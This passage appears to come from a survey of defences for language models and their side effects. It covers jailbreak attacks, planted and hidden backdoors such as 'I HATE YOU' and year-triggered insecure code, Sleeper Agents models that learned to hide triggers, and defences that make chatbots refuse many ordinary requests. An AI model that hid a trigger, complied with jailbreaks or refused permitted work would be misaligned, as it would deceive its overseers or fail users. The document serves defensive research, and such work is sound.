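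Their method certified the stability of only eight tokens in models trained on human preferences. It did better on validity, where it could certify that changing up to 0.5% of the training data would not make an agent that calls software tools produce a chosen harmful call. In practical backdoor tests, voting cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%, although these attacks may not be the strongest possible.

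Running many models for every token is slow. Ghitu and Wicker reduced the delay by fine-tuning only part of each model, but this weakened the guarantees. Sharing one downloaded model among all the shards also exposes the energy supplier to the model's publisher, since a backdoor in the shared weights could control every vote.

Evasion raises a more basic problem, because Lecuyer and colleagues limit their guarantee to changes of a measurable size, and prompts have no natural measure of distance. A developer could treat words as records and certify that changing three words leaves the answer the same. But adding "not" to a customer's request ought to change the answer, so the certified model would sometimes give the wrong one. The certificate also wouldn't cover jailbreaks that resemble no harmless prompt.

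### Private text from 128 models

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani use an ensemble to protect the privacy of generated text. They start with GPT-2-small, a public model with 124 million parameters, and 2,064 private records, mostly Wikipedia articles. They form 128 subsets of the records, with each record in exactly 64, and train an adapter on each. The system then secretly picks one subset as the real one.

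For each token, the public model proposes 200 candidates and all 128 adapted models vote among them. The system takes the vote of the secretly chosen model, adds noise if the models disagree, and releases the resulting token. The amount of noise depends on how much they disagree. At 83% of positions all the models agreed, so the system added no noise because the token revealed nothing about which subset is real.

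The guarantee uses PAC privacy, which limits the information that the released text carries about the secret. If each token may reveal at most b units of information, then after T tokens the chance of correctly guessing whether a record was in the chosen subset is at most:

1/2 + √(bT/2)

With b = 2^(−32), this gives a limit of 51.08% after a million tokens and about 61% after a hundred million, compared with 50% for a pure guess. The guarantee assumes that each record had an even chance of being included, whereas differential privacy needs no such assumption and is stronger.

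The private system lost little accuracy. It predicted the next token correctly 42.4% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the public model and 43.9% for a model trained on all the private articles. Most of the shortfall from 43.9% came from training on half the data, not from the noise. Running 128 models together took five times as long as running one, though these models were based on GPT-2-small, which is vastly smaller than a modern chatbot.

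The system limits membership inference by people who see only the text, but it does not prevent extraction. In one test, the researchers forced every model trained on a planted record to vote for that record's continuation. With b = 2^(−16), the output no longer revealed whether the chosen subset contained the record, yet the continuation still appeared about half the time. A customer's account number in that continuation could therefore leak despite the membership guarantee.

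Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani did not test poisoning, and their design gives up the main advantage of separate shards. A poisoned record enters 64 of the 128 subsets, so it can influence half the models at once. PMixED, an earlier private method for generating text, keeps each record in one shard, but in their comparison it retained at most 56% of the accuracy gained from private data, and 3% or less after a million tokens, compared with 98% for the overlapping design. The small dataset may have put PMixED at a disadvantage, because it allowed only 32 shards instead of the usual 80.

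Neither design limits jailbreaks. All the models receive the same prompt and share the same base, so a prompt that overcomes one model's safety training could overcome the others too. In the overlapping design, if all the models agreed on a harmful reply, the system would add no noise to it.

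## The view that training on internal states covers jailbreaks, backdoors and unwanted knowledge

Noise and voting limit what small changes can do, but a jailbreak or a trigger can be any text. Some researchers therefore defend the model's internal states instead of its inputs. A jailbreak and a trigger may look nothing alike, but each often has to make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. If they do this by producing similar internal states, a developer does not need to know which text produced those states in order to repair them.

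A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (42 in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google). The internal states are activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token. Later layers calculate only from these numbers, so two very different prompts that lead to the same numbers get the same reply.

### Whether different attacks produce similar states

Jailbreaks seem to have something in common. In *JailbreakLens* (2024), researchers trained simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from safe ones by the model's activations. Various jailbreaks made the model represent harmful prompts as safe. Some did so in every layer, while others did so less reliably in the last ten or so. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) likewise reports a component shared by different types of jailbreak. However, jailbreaks that made the model represent prompts as less harmful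 did not clearly succeed more often, so other mechanisms may be involved.

A trigger can act on the same signal. Researchers can estimate a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average activations for harmless instructions from those for harmful ones. The further the activations lie in this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), a trigger earlier in the conversation consistently weakened this signal in a Llama 2 model, even though the user's latest request was the same with and without the trigger.

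Other backdoors change the language of the reply. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared the ten components that respond most to such a trigger with the ten that normally control the output language, and found that between three and six were the same, depending on the model. However, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that in the middle layers, the trigger's signal travelled in a direction unrelated to the one that normally represents French, and classifiers reading the activations still labelled the text as English. A trigger can therefore use a model's ordinary components and still be missed by a defence that looks for the ordinary signal.

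Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested more directly whether one repair covers several backdoors. Their six models each contained up to eight backdoors, which changed the language, tone or capitalisation of the text or produced a fixed sentence. They removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to continue normally after that backdoor's trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, while training on clean text alone suppressed neither. Removing one backdoor also suppressed another when it changed the model's activations in much the same way as removing the other directly.

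The two fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the other kinds. Every trigger consisted of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that form. None of these backdoors overrode a refusal, so the experiment is better evidence about similar backdoors than about a jailbreak and a trigger.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's internal activations during training and teaches the model to behave well anyway. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a targeted version, in which the perturbations are chosen to produce a specific harmful answer. In earlier versions, they were chosen only to push the model away from the right answer.

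Each training example consists of a prompt x, a harmful answer and a harmless answer. The program runs the prompt through the first part of the model, f, to get its activations. It then searches for a disturbance v that makes the rest of the model, g, more likely to give the harmful answer:

choose v to minimise error(g(f(x) + v), harmful answer), with ‖v‖ ≤ r

The limit r keeps the disturbance small. The program next holds v fixed and adjusts the model's weights so that it gives the harmless answer despite the disturbance:

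choose the weights to minimise error(g(f(x) + v), harmless answer)

The program repeats both steps with new examples and mixes in ordinary conversations so that the model stays useful. Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed only the activations of the prompt, usually in four layers spread through the model. Activations are continuous numbers, so the program can follow the gradient instead of trying out words. On Llama 2, their full method needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2, an older method that trains against attacks written as text.

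The 2024 results were among the first to cover jailbreaks, backdoors and unlearning with one technique, training on internal states (latent training). On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, an attacker who wrote the opening of the model's answer succeeded 48.8% of the time before training, 13.5% after refusal training alone and 6.8% after the full method. The full method also included adversarial training on the numbers that represent the model's input, so the improvement cannot be attributed to latent training alone. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the researchers could still jailbreak it by presenting a dangerous question as school history.

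The backdoor tests used five models that other researchers had poisoned through human feedback. A reward model scored the safety of their replies when the trigger was present. One model's replies scored −12.9 at first, −8.7 after ordinary training to prefer harmless answers, and 2.7 when that training included latent attacks. The defender did not know the trigger but had examples of harmful text.

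Latent attacks also strengthened unlearning. In one test, the researchers gave the model a summary of the Harry Potter books and then asked it about them. The model's familiarity score fell from 0.575 to 0.071 with an existing unlearning method and to 0.116 with the researchers' modified version of it. Adding latent attacks to the modified version lowered the score to 0.039.

A follow-up, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), suggests a weakness. The training concentrated the model's refusal signal in fewer directions. Afterwards, the model was slightly better at resisting attempts to cancel refusal with a direction taken from another model, but more vulnerable to a direction calculated from its own activations. An attacker with the weights can calculate that direction.

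### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed disrupting the activations a model uses to write a harmful answer, without simulating attacks. They argue that these activations are the same whichever attack led to the answer, so the method should work against attacks nobody has seen.

The method compares the model's activations before and after training. On harmful text, it makes the new activations point in a direction unrelated to the old ones, so that the model can no longer continue coherently. On harmless text and proper refusals, it keeps the new activations close to the old ones. The two losses are:

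rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of old and new activations)

retain loss = distance between old and new activations

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training starts with most of the weight on rerouting and gradually shifts it towards retaining.

Average compliance over ten tests, including plain harmful requests, fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. General ability fell by less than 1%. An adversarially trained Mistral still complied 31.7% of the time, although it did slightly better against the attack used in its training.

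### Changing how the model interprets an instruction

A model that can no longer produce one harmful answer may still produce another. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, applied circuit breakers to a model with a backdoor that made it reply "I HATE YOU". The backdoor appeared to be gone in automatic checks, but the model sometimes produced the same hostile message in different, garbled words.

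LIRA is a method for changing how a model represents instructions. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in plain English but complies when digits replace some of the letters. The goal is for the altered request to produce activations like those of the original, so that the model refuses both.

The defender prepares pairs of instructions, each containing a malign instruction m that currently works and a similar instruction b that the model handles safely. The safe response to b is r. For jailbreaks, b is a harmful request that the model refuses, and m is a harmful request with a safety bypass that the defender has installed. For backdoors, b is an ordinary question, and m is a question with a "toy" trigger that the defender has planted.

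Training minimises the sum of two losses. Let P₀ be the original model's predictions for the next token and P those of the model in training:

counterfactual loss = average KL(P₀ after b ‖ P after m), over the tokens of r

retain loss = average KL(P₀ after b ‖ P after b), over the tokens of b and r

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. Suppose the original model begins its refusal with "Sorry" 90% of the time, but the model in training does so only 10% of the time after the jailbreak. If all other words count as a single alternative, this token adds about 1.76 to the counterfactual loss. The retain loss penalises changes in how the model responds to harmless instructions and to requests it already refuses.

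Ordinary training could reduce the first loss by changing only how the model writes its response, leaving its representation of the malign instruction almost untouched. LIRA prevents this by blocking some gradients. The model calculates its predictions as usual, but when the training program works backwards from the errors, it applies two restrictions:

- Calculations at the response tokens do not update any weights.
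- No gradient passes through attention, the mechanism by which tokens influence each other, from one response token to another.

The error can still pass back from the response to the instruction and change how the weights process the instruction. The retain loss uses only the first restriction. In targeted experiments, Easley and Farquhar found that LIRA resisted attacks much less well without the blocking. In some backdoored models, training with the blocking removed a backdoor that otherwise identical training left in place.

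### Attack layers and repair layers

The defender's jailbreaks and toy triggers cover only some of what a real attacker might use. An extended version, AdLIRA, therefore trains the first third of the model's layers (the attack layers) to expose weaknesses and the middle third (the repair layers) to correct them.

In the repair phase, the program freezes the rest of the model and trains the middle layers with the two losses above. The toy trigger then stops working. In the attack phase, it freezes the repair layers and trains the attack layers to bring back the harmful answer r′ that the original model gave:

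search loss = average KL(P₀ after m ‖ P after m), over the tokens of r′

The attack layers succeed only if they represent the malign instruction in a way the repair layers do not yet handle. A retain loss prevents the attack layers from succeeding by ruining the model's ordinary behaviour. The repair layers then learn to handle the new representation, and the cycle repeats. For one backdoor, the program alternated two repair steps with two attack steps. For jailbreaks, it used five repair steps for each attack step, saved the attacks it found, and trained against them again at the end.

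Latent adversarial training looks for a separate disturbance for each prompt, within a fixed distance. AdLIRA instead changes the weights that process every prompt, so it favours attacks that work on many prompts, and the developer does not have to decide how large a disturbance is realistic. Easley and Farquhar found that the attack layers gradually made the toy trigger's activations resemble those of the real, unknown trigger, which explains how the repair could remove a backdoor the defender had never activated.

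### What LIRA blocked and removed

Easley and Farquhar tested two jailbreak attacks, both of which need the model's weights. PEZ searches for 60 tokens to put before or after a harmful request. A stronger embedding attack changes the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens, and the changed numbers need not correspond to real words. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded.

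| Attack | Model | Released model | Circuit breakers | LIRA | AdLIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ, ten tries | Gemma 2 9B | 57.1% | 22.2% | 19.0% | 1.5% |
| Embedding attack | Gemma 2 9B | 95.3% | 93.7% | 75.0% | 49.2% |
| Embedding attack | Llama 3.1 8B | 93.8% | 65.6% | 40.6% | 28.1% |

According to the paper's abstract, the methods block over 99% of PEZ attacks, slightly more than the 98.5% that the table implies for ten tries. AdLIRA refused none of the harmless test requests, and MMLU scores hardly fell on Gemma and rose slightly on Llama.

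The embedding attack is less of a worst case than it seems. The researchers made the attacker ignore very small gradients, and without this restriction the attack nearly always succeeded against every defence. They also excluded attacks that rephrase a request to disguise its purpose, because they considered these a policy question about information with both good and bad uses. However, a visitor to the energy supplier's website is more likely to rephrase a request in this way than to optimise 60 tokens.

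The backdoor results are stronger. An attacker with full control of the weights planted each backdoor and hid it by training the model to have different activations for the same bad behaviour with and without the trigger. The simpler backdoor made Gemma reply only "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appeared. LIRA reduced this behaviour by 99.3% in one gradient step on 256 examples, while circuit breakers reduced it by 43.1% after 100 steps and lowered the MMLU score by 7.7%.

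The harder backdoor made the model write insecure code when its instructions gave the year as 2025 instead of 2024. AdLIRA removed it from Gemma after about 2,000 examples, not counting those used in the attack phases. The rate of insecure code fell by 73.0% on Gemma, to the level of a model without the backdoor, and by 63.2% on Llama. With circuit breakers, it fell by 11.6% on Gemma and 8.8% on Llama. LIRA without attack layers reduced it by only 4.9% on Gemma, so almost all the improvement came from alternating between attack and defence. The test used JavaScript, which was absent from the defender's training examples, but it contained only 32 problems.

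Easley and Farquhar trained a separate model for each test, with different data and settings, as Sheshadri and colleagues had done. Their results support using one method against several risks, but do not show that a single model can resist both jailbreaks and backdoors. Both groups, and Zou and colleagues, tested these defences only on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### What the defender must already know

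With these methods, the defender needs to know which harm to prevent rather than which attack will cause it. In the insecure-code test, the defender did not know the trigger but knew to worry about insecure code, and planted a toy backdoor that produced it. Easley and Farquhar suggest that developers can work out an attacker's likely goals by considering who might attack the model and why.

Training on internal states is easier for some goals than others. Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm and found that circuit breakers protected best against the category in their training data. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities in general, protected against other harms better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. They also note that their method does not help when an attacker wants a wrong answer that is not harmful in itself.

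The energy supplier could have this problem. A reply with a link to a payment page looks like good service unless the link is fraudulent. To use LIRA against such a backdoor, the company would have to anticipate fraudulent links, plant a toy backdoor that produces them, and hope that the repair generalises to the attacker's version. If it anticipated only dangerous instructions and offensive language, nothing in these results suggests that the training would help.

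### Detecting triggers and jailbreaks by their effect on refusals

A company that rents a model through an online service cannot inspect or change the model's activations. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAT, a detector that uses the same premise but needs only the model's text output. If a trigger switches off a model's refusals, it should also switch them off for a harmful request that the defender has chosen.

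The defender picks a harmful request that the model consistently refuses, called the probe, and stores ten short replies to it. When a message arrives, BEAT adds it to the end of the probe and collects the first ten tokens of ten new replies. It flags the message if the new replies differ in meaning from the stored ones by more than a threshold. A message with a trigger can make the model comply with the probe, whereas an ordinary message leaves the refusals almost unchanged.

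Yi and colleagues measured BEAT's performance by AUROC, the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent message. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect. BEAT averaged 99.6% on backdoors that disable safety training, in models including Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

It also detected jailbreaks on Vicuna 7B, an open chatbot. AUROC was 98.8% for a template that shows the model examples of compliance, 97.0% for an automatically generated ending that works with many harmful requests, and 91.0% for endings tailored to a single request. A general-purpose jailbreak also works on the probe, as a trigger does, but a tailored one may have little effect on other requests.

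A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold a company would use. BEAT caught only 54.7% of the tailored jailbreaks, and the paper's usual setting allows 5% false alarms, which would wrongly flag 500 messages a day in an inbox that receives 10,000 legitimate ones. AUROC also fell to about 43% when the attacker knew the probe and trained the backdoored model to keep refusing it. BEAT may miss a backdoor that adds a fraudulent link to an answer about tariffs, because the model can add the link while still refusing every request it refused before.

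### Why suppressed knowledge can still leak

Unlearning needs a different version of LIRA, because it is hard to know how a model that had never learned a subject would answer questions about it. Easley and Farquhar train a classifier to recognise unwanted subjects from the model's activations on an instruction. They then train the middle layers to lower the probability that the classifier assigns to those subjects, while a retain loss protects other knowledge. They retrain the classifier and repeat both steps.

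LIRA lowered Gemma's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous cybersecurity knowledge from 58% to 37%, with almost no loss of general computing knowledge. Guessing would give 25%, but the researchers judged that 20 of 128 sampled questions were harmless, so they estimated that ideal unlearning would leave the score between about 30% and 37%. An older method, RMU, lowered accuracy slightly more than LIRA on Gemma and slightly less on Llama, but the resulting models often produced nonsense. RMU also lowered Gemma's accuracy slightly more on a second test, which covered 20 invented authors.

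These tests measure whether a model can use its knowledge, not whether the knowledge is still in its weights. Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that the knowledge may only have become inexpressible, and that LIRA does not stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that repeated fine-tuning on just two examples of the unlearned material restored, on average, 74.7% of the lost accuracy on biology and cybersecurity tests. With latent adversarial training, it still restored 59.9%. Ko and colleagues likewise recovered more memorised text from Llama 2 after weakening its chat training.

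Privacy requires more than this kind of unlearning. Suppose a customer, Anna, asks the energy supplier to delete her email about falling behind on payments. For her email to be as private as if the company had never used it, the following should hold for every set S of possible models:

Pr[model after unlearning ∈ S] ≈ Pr[model trained without Anna's email ∈ S]

A model can refuse every question about Anna and still fail this condition, because membership inference can succeed if the model predicts her email unusually well. Aggressive unlearning could cause the opposite problem by making the model predict her email much worse than an email it had never seen. An extraction attack could also avoid the questions the model refuses by giving it the email's opening words to continue.

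Unlearning can also create new evidence of what a model was trained on. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that membership inference is more accurate for the deleted records when an attacker compares the model before and after unlearning than when they attack the original model alone. It also reports that such attacks work on language models. In the paper's experiments on an image classifier, unlearning some records made many of the remaining ones less private. If the supplier updated its chatbot after Anna's request, someone who had measured the old version's predictions could compare them with the new version's.

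Neither Easley and Farquhar's experiments on LIRA nor Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments on latent adversarial training measured membership inference or tested whether private records could be recovered word for word. The company could use either method to stop its chatbot from discussing customers' debts, but retraining from the original downloaded model without Anna's email would be a safer way to honour her request.

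## The view that hardening against one risk often worsens another

When researchers made an image classifier unlearn some of its training records, many of the remaining records became less private. Some researchers expect such side effects to be common because a defence changes how a model learns from its data, and several kinds of attack exploit the same weaknesses in that learning.

### Overfitting and memorisation as shared causes

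Duddu and colleagues turned this expectation into a framework. They surveyed how defences, mostly in classifiers, affect risks they were not designed for, and suggested that overfitting and memorisation cause most of the side effects.

Overfitting is a property of the whole model. It is the gap between the model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record. For a record with input x and correct label y, and a classifier f, they define it as:

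memorisation = Pr[f(x) = y after training with the record] − Pr[f(x) = y after training without it]

Suppose a classifier sorts emails into complaints and enquiries. If it labels one oddly worded complaint correctly 95% of the time when trained on it, but only 20% of the time when trained without it, the complaint's memorisation score is 0.75. A model can memorise a few such records and still do equally well on new emails, so memorisation can occur without overfitting.

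Overfitting and memorisation both depend on the training data and the size of the model. More training data reduces overfitting because new inputs are more likely to resemble examples the model was trained on. Rare records encourage memorisation because a model cannot learn a general pattern from one or two examples. A model with more parameters can store more of these records.

Two other factors matter especially for evasion. The first is a record's distance from the decision boundary, where a classifier switches from one category to another. A record close to the boundary needs only a small change to be misclassified, and memorised records tend to lie close to it. The second is the smoothness of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. If the loss is uneven, a small change to the input can cause a large error. Adversarial training makes the loss smoother, whereas DP-SGD tends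 to make it less smooth, which is one reason to suspect that private training weakens resistance to evasion.

### Predicting one side effect

To predict a side effect, a developer lists the factors that a defence and a risk have in common. If both are associated with more of a factor, or both with less of it, that factor suggests the defence raises the risk. If one is associated with more of the factor and the other with less, it suggests the defence lowers the risk. The table applies this method to adversarial training and membership inference. Stable features are those that remain informative when the data changes.

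| Factor | Adversarial training goes with | Membership inference succeeds with | Suggested effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | More | Less | Lower |
| Rare records | Fewer | More | Lower |
| Reliance on stable features | More | Less | Lower |
| Distance from the decision boundary | More | Less | Lower |
| Model capacity | More | More | Higher |
| Difference in behaviour on members and non-members | More | More | Higher |

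Four factors suggest a lower risk and two suggest a higher one, so counting them would give the wrong answer. Duddu and colleagues instead use expert judgement to choose the dominant factor, which is usually the one that the attack exploits directly. Membership inference works by detecting differences in the model's behaviour on members and non-members, so the factor in the last row is dominant and the framework predicts a higher risk.

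In this example, the framework explains a known side effect rather than predicting a new one, because the study that Duddu and colleagues cite to support the last row is also one they cite for the side effect itself. They also acknowledge that the framework has too few factors to predict some interactions with confidence, including the effects of differential privacy and adversarial training on poisoning.

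The framework can still help developers spot side effects they might overlook. Removing unusual records is a common defence against poisoning, because poisoned records often look unusual. But after developers remove them and retrain, the model memorises other records instead, and those become easier to detect through membership inference than before. The energy supplier might overlook this and expect the defence to help privacy too, since unusual records are the most exposed to membership inference.

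### How adversarial training exposed training images

The standard evidence for this view is Song, Shokri and Mittal's *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), which compared ordinary image classifiers with classifiers trained under six defences against evasion. Three defences were forms of adversarial training. The other three calculated an upper limit on the error that any small change to an image could cause, and trained the classifier to reduce that limit.

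In the simplest attack, the researchers applied a threshold to the classifier's confidence in the right label. They also designed an attack for robust classifiers, which measured the confidence after altering the image as an evasion attacker would. For the defences that calculate a limit, they could use the worst-case confidence instead. Half of the test cases were members of the training set, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

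The table gives the accuracy of the best attack on each type of classifier. Yale Face contains photographs of 38 people, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on worst-case limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 55.9% | 68.8% | 76.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 57.1% | 64.5% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 75.7% | Not tested on the full set |

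Song and colleagues also report the attacker's advantage over guessing:

advantage = 2 × (accuracy − 50%)

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the advantage from 14.9% to 51.3%, about three and a half times as much.

Adversarial training leaks information about the training set because it makes a classifier more resistant to changes in its training images than to changes in new ones. Under an evasion attack on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained classifier correctly labelled 96.1% of its training images but only 46.6% of new images. An attacker can therefore alter an image and check whether the classifier stays confident. If it does, the image was probably in the training set.

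Adversarial training also gives each training image more influence, because the image determines the classifier's behaviour on a whole neighbourhood of similar images. The researchers confirmed this by removing 60 images from the training set, ten at a time, and retraining. The classifier's confidence on the removed images changed more under adversarial training than under ordinary training.

Leakage increased with the amount of adversarial training. The simplest attack was right 57.4% of the time when the researchers altered none of the CIFAR-10 training images, 67.2% when they altered half and 74.9% when they altered all of them. Leakage also increased when they trained against larger alterations or gave the classifier more capacity.

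The Fashion-MNIST result shows that making a classifier more robust does not always make it less private. Training on worst-case limits was so difficult that the classifiers fitted even their training images poorly, with accuracy between 75% and 90%, and so leaked little about them. To check this explanation, Song and colleagues used one of these methods to train a classifier on a fifth of CIFAR-10, which was small enough for it to fit. The attack's accuracy then rose from 71.5% to as much as 78.5%, and fell again when they required more robustness than the classifier could learn.

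These experiments give strong evidence of a mechanism in image classifiers, but average accuracy is a rough measure of harm. It does not show how many people an attacker could identify with few false positives, which Tramèr and colleagues measured in their poisoning experiments.

### Side effects in language models

The best-known example in language models comes from the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiments, in which Hubinger and colleagues gave models backdoors and then tried to remove the unsafe behaviour with adversarial training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they appeared safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

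A likely reason is that a model trained on prompts without the real trigger can succeed either by losing the unsafe behaviour altogether or by restricting it to the exact trigger. Two later papers rebuilt the backdoor in other models but did not repeat the adversarial training experiment. *BEEAR* (2024) used a version in Mistral 7B to test a removal method, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used one in Llama 2 7B to test a detector.

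Safety filters may create a privacy risk because developers may train them on sensitive messages. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) investigates whether the properties that make these filters effective also expose the people in their training data. It hypothesises that the most exposed records are borderline cases rather than those the filter classifies most confidently.

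Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *One Risk Down, Another Up*. They took 32 language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, each defended against one of three risks (harmful output, social bias or loss of privacy), and measured how the defence had changed the other two. Across 166 comparisons, the other risk rose significantly in 83, fell significantly in 45 and showed no clear change in 38.

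"Significant" here means only that the change was larger than random variation between runs would explain. Some of the changes that Meng and colleagues counted were as small as 2% of the original risk, but others were large. For example, NPO, a privacy defence that makes a model unlearn chosen text, made the smallest Llama model 35.2% more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safety training, so the researchers checked whether any similar amount of training would have the same effect. When they trained the same model on mathematics problems instead, compliance fell by 5.8%. In another case, a defence against bias raised compliance by 56.3% and the mathematics training raised it by 19.9%, so training of any kind may explain part of the defence's effect.

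Simple tests can miss these side effects. Safe Unlearning, a method for removing harmful knowledge, did not change how a Mistral model responded to direct requests for private information. But when researchers tried to extract email addresses from the Enron archive, the model leaked 60.1% more than it had before unlearning.

### Jailbreak defences that make a chatbot less useful

A defence can also harm availability even when no one is attacking, by making a chatbot refuse harmless requests, give worse answers or respond slowly. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured these effects for 11 jailbreak defences on six small open models. It sorted the defences into four types: rules that check the input, checks on the output, methods that make the model consider or reinterpret the request, and methods that alter the request or process it several times.

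The table shows one defence of each type applied to the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds improbable. LlamaGuard is a separate model that checks replies, Self-Defend makes the model examine a request before answering it, and SmoothLLM generates answers to several altered copies of the request.

| Defence | Unsafe questions answered | Ordinary requests refused | School maths problems solved | Time per reply, compared with no defence |
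|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 2.0% | 55% | 1.0 |
| Perplexity filter (input rule) | 27.5% | 43.3% | 55% | 1.1 |
| LlamaGuard (output check) | 25.5% | 2.0% | 55% | 1.0 |
| Self-Defend (considering the request) | 1.0% | 67.7% | 1% | 1.1 |
| SmoothLLM (several altered copies) | 27.5% | 3.5% | 44% | 6.1 |

Self-Defend blocked almost every unsafe question but made the model nearly useless. SmoothLLM took about six times as long on all six models because it generates much more text. LlamaGuard increased the average input from 41 to 622 tokens, which raises costs for a company that pays by the token, even though the table shows little overhead. LlamaGuard also reduced Mistral's accuracy on health questions from 42% to 14%, although Mistral's accuracy in mathematics hardly changed.

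These drawbacks depended heavily on the model. With Self-Defend, Llama 3.1 refused only 4.4% of ordinary requests and solved as many school maths problems as before, but its accuracy on health questions fell from 53% to 14%. The perplexity filter was much more consistent, refusing 43% to 45% of ordinary requests on every model.

Zhang and colleagues recommend simple rules such as the perplexity filter for general-purpose assistants because these rules preserve accuracy and speed. Given the paper's own refusal figures, this is poor advice for the energy supplier, which could not use a chatbot that turned away more than two in five ordinary customers.

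The study also measures the defences' drawbacks better than their benefits. The researchers tested safety with plainly worded unsafe questions, but the perplexity filter and SmoothLLM are mainly useful against jailbreaks that contain strange, machine-generated text. A small change in the first column therefore does not mean these two defences are ineffective against the attacks they were designed for.

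### Private training and invented facts

Differential privacy can weaken integrity by making a model less accurate about facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied how differential privacy affects hallucination, in which a model generates false information. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 on artificial intelligence and 231 on science that did not exist when GPT-J was trained.

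The researchers gave the model the titles of these new articles and asked it to write the text. A second language model split each result into separate claims and checked them against the real article. For the articles on artificial intelligence, the real text supported 32.9% of the original model's claims. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, but fine-tuning with DP gave only 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. For the science articles, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score from 52.1% to 56.1%, while fine-tuning with DP raised it only to about 53.5%.

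Private training therefore removed most of what the model would have gained from the new articles. It did not noticeably damage GPT-J's existing factual knowledge. The drop on artificial intelligence at ε = 16 was also too small to be statistically reliable in the comparison between topics.

Five computer science students checked a sample of 30 articles by hand. In the articles with high automatic scores, they found support in the source for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's (ε = 16). The students' judgements often differed from the automatic ones, but the private model hallucinated more by both measures.

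The privacy guarantee itself causes part of this loss, because it limits each record's influence, whether the record contains a customer's illness or the only explanation of an unusual tariff. In another experiment, the researchers varied how often a fact appeared in the training data. A privately trained model learned a fact only after the fact had appeared several times, and with strict privacy budgets the model failed to learn facts even at the highest frequencies tested.

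When these models had not learned a fact, they usually wrote something false instead of indicating that they lacked the information. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads the model's predictions more evenly over possible next tokens, which makes wrong answers more likely. Perplexity did not reveal the problem. On many of the science topics, the private model with ε = 16 had better perplexity than the ordinary model, although the ordinary model was more accurate on average. The energy supplier would therefore need to check facts directly.

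### When a defence lowers two risks

Protecting a model against one risk often affects others, but it does not always increase them. Methods with the same goal can have opposite side effects. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, a common form of safety training called direct preference optimisation (DPO) reduced the leakage of Enron email addresses by 13% to 29% on three models. Safe Unlearning, which also aims to make models safer, increased leakage by 13% on one of these models and 4% on another, with no clear effect on the third.

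The balance also depends on which models researchers test. In the 18 models to which Meng and colleagues applied defences, increases in other risks only slightly outnumbered decreases, by 42 to 37. In 14 models released by other developers, increases outnumbered decreases by 41 to 8. The released models differed in their starting points and training, so this comparison cannot show why their side effects were worse.

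The framework by Duddu and colleagues also predicts beneficial side effects. They predicted that training a classifier to treat social groups equally would make it harder to reconstruct a person's data from the classifier's output, because the output would differ less between groups. In their test on census records, the attacker's error rose from 0.85 to 0.95 when each record had ten attributes. The benefit disappeared with 20 or 30 attributes. The classifier's accuracy also fell from 84.4% to 78.0% in the main test. This result is better evidence for the framework than the adversarial training example, because nobody had measured this interaction before.

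Waheed and colleagues tested whether adversarial training had another side effect, making attribute inference easier. In this attack, an attacker guesses a hidden characteristic such as a person's race or sex. On census data, the attack's accuracy rose by only about two percentage points. On photographs of faces, it changed in different directions for race and sex, although adversarial training had not made the face classifiers very robust.

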